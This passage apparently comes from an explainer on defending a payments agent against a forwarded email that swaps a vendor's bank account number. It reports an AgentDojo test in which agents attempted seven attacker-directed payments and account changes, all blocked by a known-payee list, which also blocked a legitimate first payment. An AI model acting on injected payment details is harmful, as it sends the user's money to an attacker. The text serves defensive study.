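Brightwater can add the confirmed number to its list of known payees, and the agent can use it for later invoices without another call. Kodathala tested such a list on banking tasks from AgentDojo. The list blocked all seven of the payments and other account changes that the agents attempted for an attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80%. Asking for confirmation of a first payment would be more useful than refusing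 it.

Until someone confirms the number, the agent can still read the email as long as it doesn't use the number in a write operation. It could compare the message with Brightwater's records and report that Northgate's account on file is 4471-0093, that the forwarded message gives 9920-5518, and that nobody has verified the change. It could also prepare the payment to the old account and hold it. But it must not fetch a link from the email or send a reply automatically, because either could pass information to the attacker.
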